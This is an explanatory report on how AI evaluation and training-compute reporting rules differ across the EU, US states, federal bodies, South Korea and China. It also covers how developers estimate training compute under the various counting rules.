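# Incompatible AI Evaluation and Compute-Reporting Standards in Force at the Same Time

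## What makes two AI standards incompatible?

A standard is a document that sets a common way to describe, make or measure something, so that one party can rely on another's results without repeating the work. Two standards are incompatible when a result that is valid under one cannot be used under the other without new work or some loss of accuracy. Public rules for AI now cover how much computation a developer used to train a model and how the finished model performs on tests. Several governments and testing bodies wrote these rules within a few years of each other and for different purposes, and the rules do not match.

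### Laws, technical standards and guidance

Trade law distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which the US government's International Trade Administration describes as documents "with which compliance is voluntary". A legislature can turn a standard into a technical regulation by citing it in a statute, without changing the standard's text. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* directs governments to specify performance rather than design where appropriate. A performance rule for AI might require a developer to show that a model gives no real help to someone building a weapon but leave the choice of test open, so two authorities could adopt identical wording and still end up with different tests.

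Guidance is weaker still, because it recommends practices and nobody certifies compliance with it. The US standards agency NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated testing. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST conceded that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

The European Union's harmonised AI standards fall between voluntary and mandatory. The AI Act states duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Following the resulting harmonised standard is formally voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to have complied, while others must prove compliance some other way. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the standing of such standards as "quasi-legal".

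Incompatibility between two AI standards comes from differences in their content, not from a difference in legal force alone. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that one country may require a test that another merely encourages. If the test is the same in both, the developer runs it once.

### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a fractional part. Chip makers rate their products in operations per second, which is a speed, while training compute is a total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. The largest models now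 take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Legislators want to regulate only the most capable models, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute gives them a measure they can use earlier. The article lists six reasons for using it: compute tracks performance, training requires it, it is an objective quantity, developers can estimate it before training, inspectors can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms because a frontier training run costs millions of dollars.

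The first of these reasons is the most important, but the evidence for it is mixed. As compute, data and model size increase together, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though for many tasks an all-or-nothing score is the one that matters.

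Compute thresholds also miss some risks. Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool very different from large language models, to search for toxic molecules and found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. The article cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about thirty months.

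A newer objection is that training compute leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it reasons for longer or samples many answers and keeps the best. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey attaches a duty to inference. Both works conclude that training compute can identify models that deserve a closer look, but that assessing them requires testing.

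### Evaluations and harnesses

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, but organisations use the word differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guide *Best Practice* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that other organisations call that a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

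Testing a model requires software that feeds in the tasks, decides how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use, collects the output and scores it. This software and its settings are called the harness. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, calls the harness a "measurement contract" and argues that it now determines what a score means. On this view, a percentage reported without its harness is not very informative.

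### Five ways in which standards differ

The most visible difference is the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that estimate, GPT-5 exceeds the EU threshold but not the one in the US bill.

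Rules may also differ in the unit they use. The EU threshold counts floating-point operations; the US executive order of 2023, since revoked, also counted integer operations. Proposed international treaties use a wider range of units. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures limit total operations, operations after the main training run, operations per second, or the number of chips (in one case, 16 of Nvidia's H100s). Converting a speed to a total depends on how long the hardware runs. A cluster running at 10¹⁷ operations per second needs 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a cap on speed and a cap on the total can apply to different developers.

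Standards can also differ in their counting rules, which determine what compute goes into the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU also counts other work that raises capability before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run and 3 × 10²⁴ for the other work, the EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which crosses the EU threshold, while the final run alone does not.

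Test procedures also differ, in ways that are harder to see from outside. The International Network lists choices that alter a result, including how long the model may reason, whether its safeguards are on, and how the scorer combines repeated attempts. The last choice can outweigh all the others. If a model solves a task in one try out of five, an evaluator who averages over attempts will on average report 20%, while one who gives credit if any of ten independent attempts succeeds will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

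Fifth, standards differ in what evidence a developer must hand over, to whom and by when. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have given large developers 15 days to report a safety incident to a state office. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models instead sets requirements for the quality of the evidence. Evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal validity (the test measures what its designers intended) and external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists these differing standards of evidence among the obstacles to writing one safety argument for several jurisdictions.

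### Three degrees of incompatibility

In the mildest case, a developer can comply with both standards by spending extra staff time. If its model exceeds both the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds, it can obey both rules by filing two reports and meeting the earlier deadline. Much of what the policy literature calls incompatibility is of this kind. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) criticizes "potentially incompatible" certification schemes and cites the separate risk categories of the EU and Colorado, which have no official crosswalk (a table matching one set of requirements to the other). A company subject to both has to classify its system twice, which is tedious but possible.

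Standards are harder to reconcile when the result itself needs conversion. A developer can convert a compute total from the narrow count to the EU's count only if it kept records of the fine-tuning and the synthetic data. If two evaluators differed only in how they scored a test, one of them can rescore the saved output. If the model had different tools or less time to reason, someone must run the test again, because the output that the second standard requires was never produced.

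The most serious degree of incompatibility is contradiction, where obeying one rule breaks the other. Nobody seems to have documented two compute-reporting or evaluation rules that contradict each other. The closest claim concerns what models tell users. In July 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, announced a proposed policy statement aimed at state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The agency argues that the Colorado law pushes companies to alter their models' output, and that a company that complied would be deceiving customers, who expect accurate output. Federal law forbids such deception. If the agency's account were complete, no company could comply with both laws, and federal law would override the state law to the extent of the conflict.

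In the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the commissioners accept that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by describing its model's aims truthfully. The law firm Reed Smith, in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, reads this as a call for repeated and conspicuous disclosure. A company could then comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC's policy by publishing such a disclosure, though it might be an awkward one to make.

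The legal basis is also disputed. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the agency that it cannot override state AI laws when Congress has not done so, and that the disclaimers would themselves violate free speech. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its original act with a milder, notice-based law before any court had ruled on the suits against it. At the end of November the statement was still only a proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

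Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, cited online-safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data a service could use for them. If the restriction covers only storage, a service could meet both requirements by checking a document and then deleting it. A ban on collecting the data would come much closer to a true contradiction. The example does not involve compute or model testing, and Schruers advocates a single national rule.

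### Three kinds of transition

Many of these mismatches arise during a transition, when an old rule and its rival or successor both apply. In some transitions, a permanent instrument replaces a temporary one. Harmonised standards, for instance, are meant to replace the EU's code of practice. A developer that follows the interim reading may find that the permanent text departs from it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* raises this possibility for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials in which national authorities help companies apply the AI Act before all the standards exist. An authority's interpretation could conflict with the later standard. Some temporary instruments never get a successor. The US order of 2023 set a preliminary threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry it out, but the next president revoked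 the order soon after taking office.

Another kind of change replaces several local rules with a common one. The FRONTIER Act began with a clause barring states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors proposed to turn that clause into "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. This would reduce the number of competing rules but still leave more than one, and somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. The change is not imminent. Of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered in December, two doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. The third, Schruers, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

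Tests also change, because evaluators revise them when they find errors or when the best models all score too high for a test to distinguish between them. The International Network recommends numbering versions as programmers do, with a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 marking a significant redesign and a change to 1.0.1 marking a bug fix. After a significant redesign, 70% on the old version and 70% on the new one are scores on different tests, so comparing an older model with a newer one requires running both on the same version. If the developer has withdrawn the older model, outside evaluators have only its old score to use.

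## Which rival rules apply now, and which are temporary?

In December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea have laws in force that use training compute to identify the models they cover. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. China regulates AI services without a compute threshold, the US federal government tests models only when their developers agree, and Australia has so far only proposed a law.

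Most of these regimes have no end date. The main exception is the EU's code of practice, which lasts until a European standard replaces it, at a date not yet known.

| Regime | Legal force | Trigger | Evaluation duty | Who receives reports | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding, with fines | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission; lighter duties from about 10²³ | Standardised protocols and adversarial testing | The Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | None |
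| EU code of practice | Voluntary means of showing compliance | Signature by the developer | Reproducible evaluations, written up in a model report | AI Office | July 2025 | When a harmonised standard covers the same duties |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Follow a published framework of the developer's own; summarise results | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | None |
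| New York RAISE Act | Binding | As in California | As in California | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | As in California | As in California, with a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | None |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | Agreement with the developer | None | CAISI | Agreements in place by May 2026 | None fixed |
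| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding; no fines for at least the first year | 10²⁶ FLOP or more, plus further criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | None |
| China, generative AI measures | Binding | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration | 15 August 2023 | None, though "interim" by title |

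### The European Union

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two groups by compute. The European Commission says in its published FAQ that it will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large body of data takes roughly that much compute. The threshold is only indicative, because a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and a model below it may be versatile enough. Developers of qualifying models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

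The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider (whoever puts the model on the market) must then also evaluate it with standardised protocols and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models above the threshold lose their exemptions. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it, so the deadline can fall before training has finished.

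A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so it is risky to wait for the answer before starting the evaluations. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. Company size does not affect either decision.

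Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely fall under these duties, because they become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. GPT-5's training compute is estimated at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so adapting a model of that size would have to use more than 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than most developers use to train an entire model.

The Commission's guidelines, which set out these readings, are not binding because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who departs from them will probably have to defend that choice.

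The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, offered help and treated signatories of the code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet fully implemented it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 of the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the next eight months, two models from the same developer with the same training compute can therefore be under different obligations because of their release dates.

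Even within the EU system, developers do not all submit the same evidence. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what they must upload to its secure document platform. Signatories of the code send a safety and security framework and a report on each model. Non-signatories send an account of how they intend to comply with the Act, and the Commission must then judge whether their chosen means are adequate.

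Enforcement has so far centred on incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups. The groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute use. The criticism is fair, particularly of the compute threshold, because a developer that undercounts its compute can stay below it and avoid the AI Office's closest scrutiny.

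### The code of practice and its missing successor

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until a harmonised standard is published. The Act sets no date for publication, so how long providers can rely on the code depends on how fast the European standards bodies work.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that the Commission has listed the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect. EN 18286 describes a quality management system, meaning a company's internal procedures for keeping its products up to the required standard. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, but not to general-purpose models. Since EN 18286 is the first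 standard listed and does not cover those models, the code of practice has no successor yet.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems so that the standards could be ready in time. Under the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Makers of high-risk systems can therefore hope to build their procedures once, around the final standard, whereas developers of general-purpose models had to start in 2025 with the code and may have to revise what they built.

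How much they will have to revise depends on how closely the standard follows the code. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage changes to the code in light of emerging standards, so the two could converge before the handover. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that is happening. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work. Developers without a seat on the drafting committees would probably gain the most, because they would learn earlier which of their current practices they can keep.

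### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply to developers of "frontier models", defined as broadly trained, general models that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. They impose heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect become a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway.

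Duties under the state laws depend on both compute and revenue, which produces some odd results compared with the EU's rule. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must provide a short transparency report and prompt notice of serious incidents, but not a safety framework. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under these laws. In the EU, both companies would have the full set of duties for systemic risk.

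The states also regulate evaluation less directly than the EU does. They mainly require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Developers must follow their frameworks and summarise their assessment results when they release a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, lists ten topics the framework must address, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, but does not prescribe a test. One of the ten is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so if a common evaluation standard appears, developers could adopt it through their frameworks without a change in the law.

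California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought its thresholds into line with California's. She said in a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls it "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are partly true, because the two states cover the same models and companies, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days.

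New York is now preparing to enforce its law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state has opened a portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. It has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review the companies' frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and that large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% penalty would be $600 million.

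Illinois went further than the other two by requiring audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. Because the audit checks the company's conduct, an auditor could complete it without testing any models, and a developer with a weak framework might pass by following it.

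Published summaries disagree about when other parts of the Illinois law take effect. A table in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists 2028 for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, while Davis Wright Tremaine says the whistleblower duties start in 2027. The Act sets a date of 1 January 2028 for its provisions on frameworks and audits. It sets no separate date for its provisions on transparency reports and incident reports, so they take effect with the Act on 1 January 2027. A developer who relied on the table could miss a 72-hour reporting deadline in 2027.

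Illinois requires a large developer that releases a model in 2027 to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but does not require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice, the same companies will have written one for California and New York, which they can presumably use.

California's SB 53 does not require audits, but the state's legislators have considered who should check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

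### Federal testing and the attempts to override the states

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the federal body that tests frontier models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that CAISI was entering voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working with it by early June, but developers can legally decline to take part.

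The June 2026 order provides for voluntary testing, but the administration had considered requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Officials were weighing that rule in May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about cyberattacks. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

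In September the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Neither the order nor the accord has an expiry date, but neither is very secure. A later president can revoke the order without Congress, as happened to the 2023 order.

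The administration has tried to override the state laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge them. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, Broadband Breakfast reports. In March 2026 the White House proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026). SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois regulate AI development, so they are among the laws that a statute based on this proposal would most clearly displace, but neither the order nor the proposal can displace them by itself.

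Congress has produced drafts but no law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page text that would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI systems but let them regulate how those systems are used. In exchange, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have faced audits by licensed auditors every six months, twice as often as in Illinois, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years.

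The federal duties and the freeze on state powers would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Such a law would have been another temporary standard, and if it expired, the states could have resumed where they left off. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah with his own AI safety bill, objects to any freeze of that length. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel that Keith covered.

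The same two sponsors are behind the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan now wants to add floor preemption to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves her chances in Congress, though the president could still veto the bill. In any case, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect before the new Congress meets.

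### South Korea, China and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for the Act's safety duties, ten times the EU's figure, and adds other criteria, including whether the system could seriously affect people's lives and basic rights. A developer whose system meets the threshold and these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so this grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, three weeks after the New York and Illinois laws begin.

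China's binding rules apply to services. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, regardless of how much compute it used. Although called interim, the measures have no end date and are now more than three years old. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, gives developers non-binding recommendations. A Chinese developer can therefore be subject to strict rules at home because of what its service does, and to the EU's rules because of how it trained the model.

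Australia's proposed law imposes no duties yet, so a developer there has no domestic rule of this kind to reconcile with the others.

### How many models pass each threshold

Epoch AI has the best public estimates of training compute, which it bases on what is known about a model's size, data and hardware. In *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025), it counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Developers have released many large models since then, so the figure is now a minimum.

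Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though some commentary still says that no model exceeds the threshold. The estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below it. New York's list of companies that must register also suggests that some models exceed the threshold. If OpenAI and Anthropic are large frontier developers, each must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or started to, since the definition covers both. Epoch's estimate puts GPT-5 below the threshold, so on that estimate New York would not require a transparency report for it.

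Official information should improve in 2027. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 required the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Such a list would show which companies consider themselves above 10²⁶, but not how many of their models are above it or by how much.

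## Why does the same training run produce different compute totals?

Developers usually estimate training compute from other records instead of counting operations directly. Two careful estimates of the same run can differ because they use different methods, and they can differ far more if they follow different counting rules.

Rules about which compute to count mattered less a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, puts pre-training at 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, so a rule that counted only pre-training missed little. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the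 European Commission's research centre, estimates that fine-tuning took about 1% of the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and that the work after pre-training took about 20% for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released six months later.

### Counting chips or counting parameters

The hardware-based method starts from the machines. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the formula:

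C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With the chips averaging 50% of their peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is about 10²³ FLOP.

Utilisation is often the least certain of the four. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training usually reaches 20% to 60% of peak speed, because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Someone who knows the chips and the duration but has to guess the utilisation could be wrong by a factor of three. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, mentions a cruder calculation that multiplies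 chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation. At typical utilisation rates, the result is 1.7 to 5 times too high. It can still show with little effort that a small model is far below a threshold.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter processes every token (a word or part of a word), the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

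In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Repeated tokens count each time the model trains on them. In another of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

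A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so P in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. If 10¹¹ of a model's 10¹² parameters are active, a developer who enters the full number overstates the compute total tenfold.

The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts. The Commission regards the formula as safe if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once. Every modern language model passes that test, since the threshold is only about 83,000 parameters even for a million-token input. Kaplan and colleagues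 (2020), whom the Commission cites for the formula, instead compare the input length with the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Large models have widths in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a developer who trains mostly on million-token texts should do the detailed calculation even though the Commission's test does not require it.

### The gap between the methods and the 30% margin

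Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to apply both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable variation. This difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds, but it matters to a developer near either threshold. If one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other gives 1.12 × 10²⁵, whether the model reaches the EU's threshold depends on the method used.

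The study recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). In this example, the mean is 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the true total lies within 30% of the figure they report. Providers must also document their assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits.

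The 30% margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so it is wider when a provider reports a higher figure. If the two methods give 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the margin covers both only if the provider reports the higher one. A provider that reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ could have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and its estimate would still be acceptable. But the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A provider whose first estimate is too low to trigger a notification must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold.

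The definitions in California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, don't include a method for estimating compute or an acceptable margin of error. A developer that estimates 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations has no official guidance on how sure it must be that the true number is below the 10²⁶ threshold.

Part of the gap between the methods comes from recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations to the six in the formula, so chip records can show a third more work than the formula predicts. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude recomputation on the grounds that it saves memory but does not improve the model's abilities. A developer that calculates its total from raw chip activity has to subtract it.

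Regulators can do little to check any of these figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on numbers reported by developers. Erben and colleagues suggest using each estimation method to check the other, since a large disagreement may reveal work that the developer left out. The hardware method is easier to verify from outside because a cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, whereas developers tend to treat architecture and data size as trade secrets. But chip-hours do not show what the chips were doing, so a regulator whose rule counts only some of the work still depends on the developer's own breakdown.

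### What each rule counts

The table compares five counting rules. New York's amended law and the Illinois law use the same definition as SB 53. The original New York text never took effect, but it dealt with distillation in a way that no current rule does. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher".

| Work | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
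|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Not specified | Not specified | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not specified | Not specified, but a separate test for students | Not specified | Excluded |
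| Training a reward model | Excluded | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Excluded, unless the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Not specified | Outside the cost test | Excluded | Excluded |
| Recomputation | Excluded | Not specified | Not specified | Excluded | Not specified |
| Tolerance | 30% error | None given | None given | Approximations under 5% | Up to 20% without detailed tracking |

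The Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The exceptions include evaluations, so a developer does not move closer to the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly. They also include the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that reward models can take a lot of compute and largely determine what a model learns. It notes that OpenAI researchers credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

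The EU has two definitions of training compute. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the total is cumulative and includes compute used to generate synthetic data. For models without systemic risk, where the lower figure of 10²³ applies, the total includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer near 10²³ can therefore leave out data generation that it would have to include near 10²⁵.

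The cumulative total can also grow after release. The Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model released at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can cross the threshold months later through updates. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a given period, such as six months.

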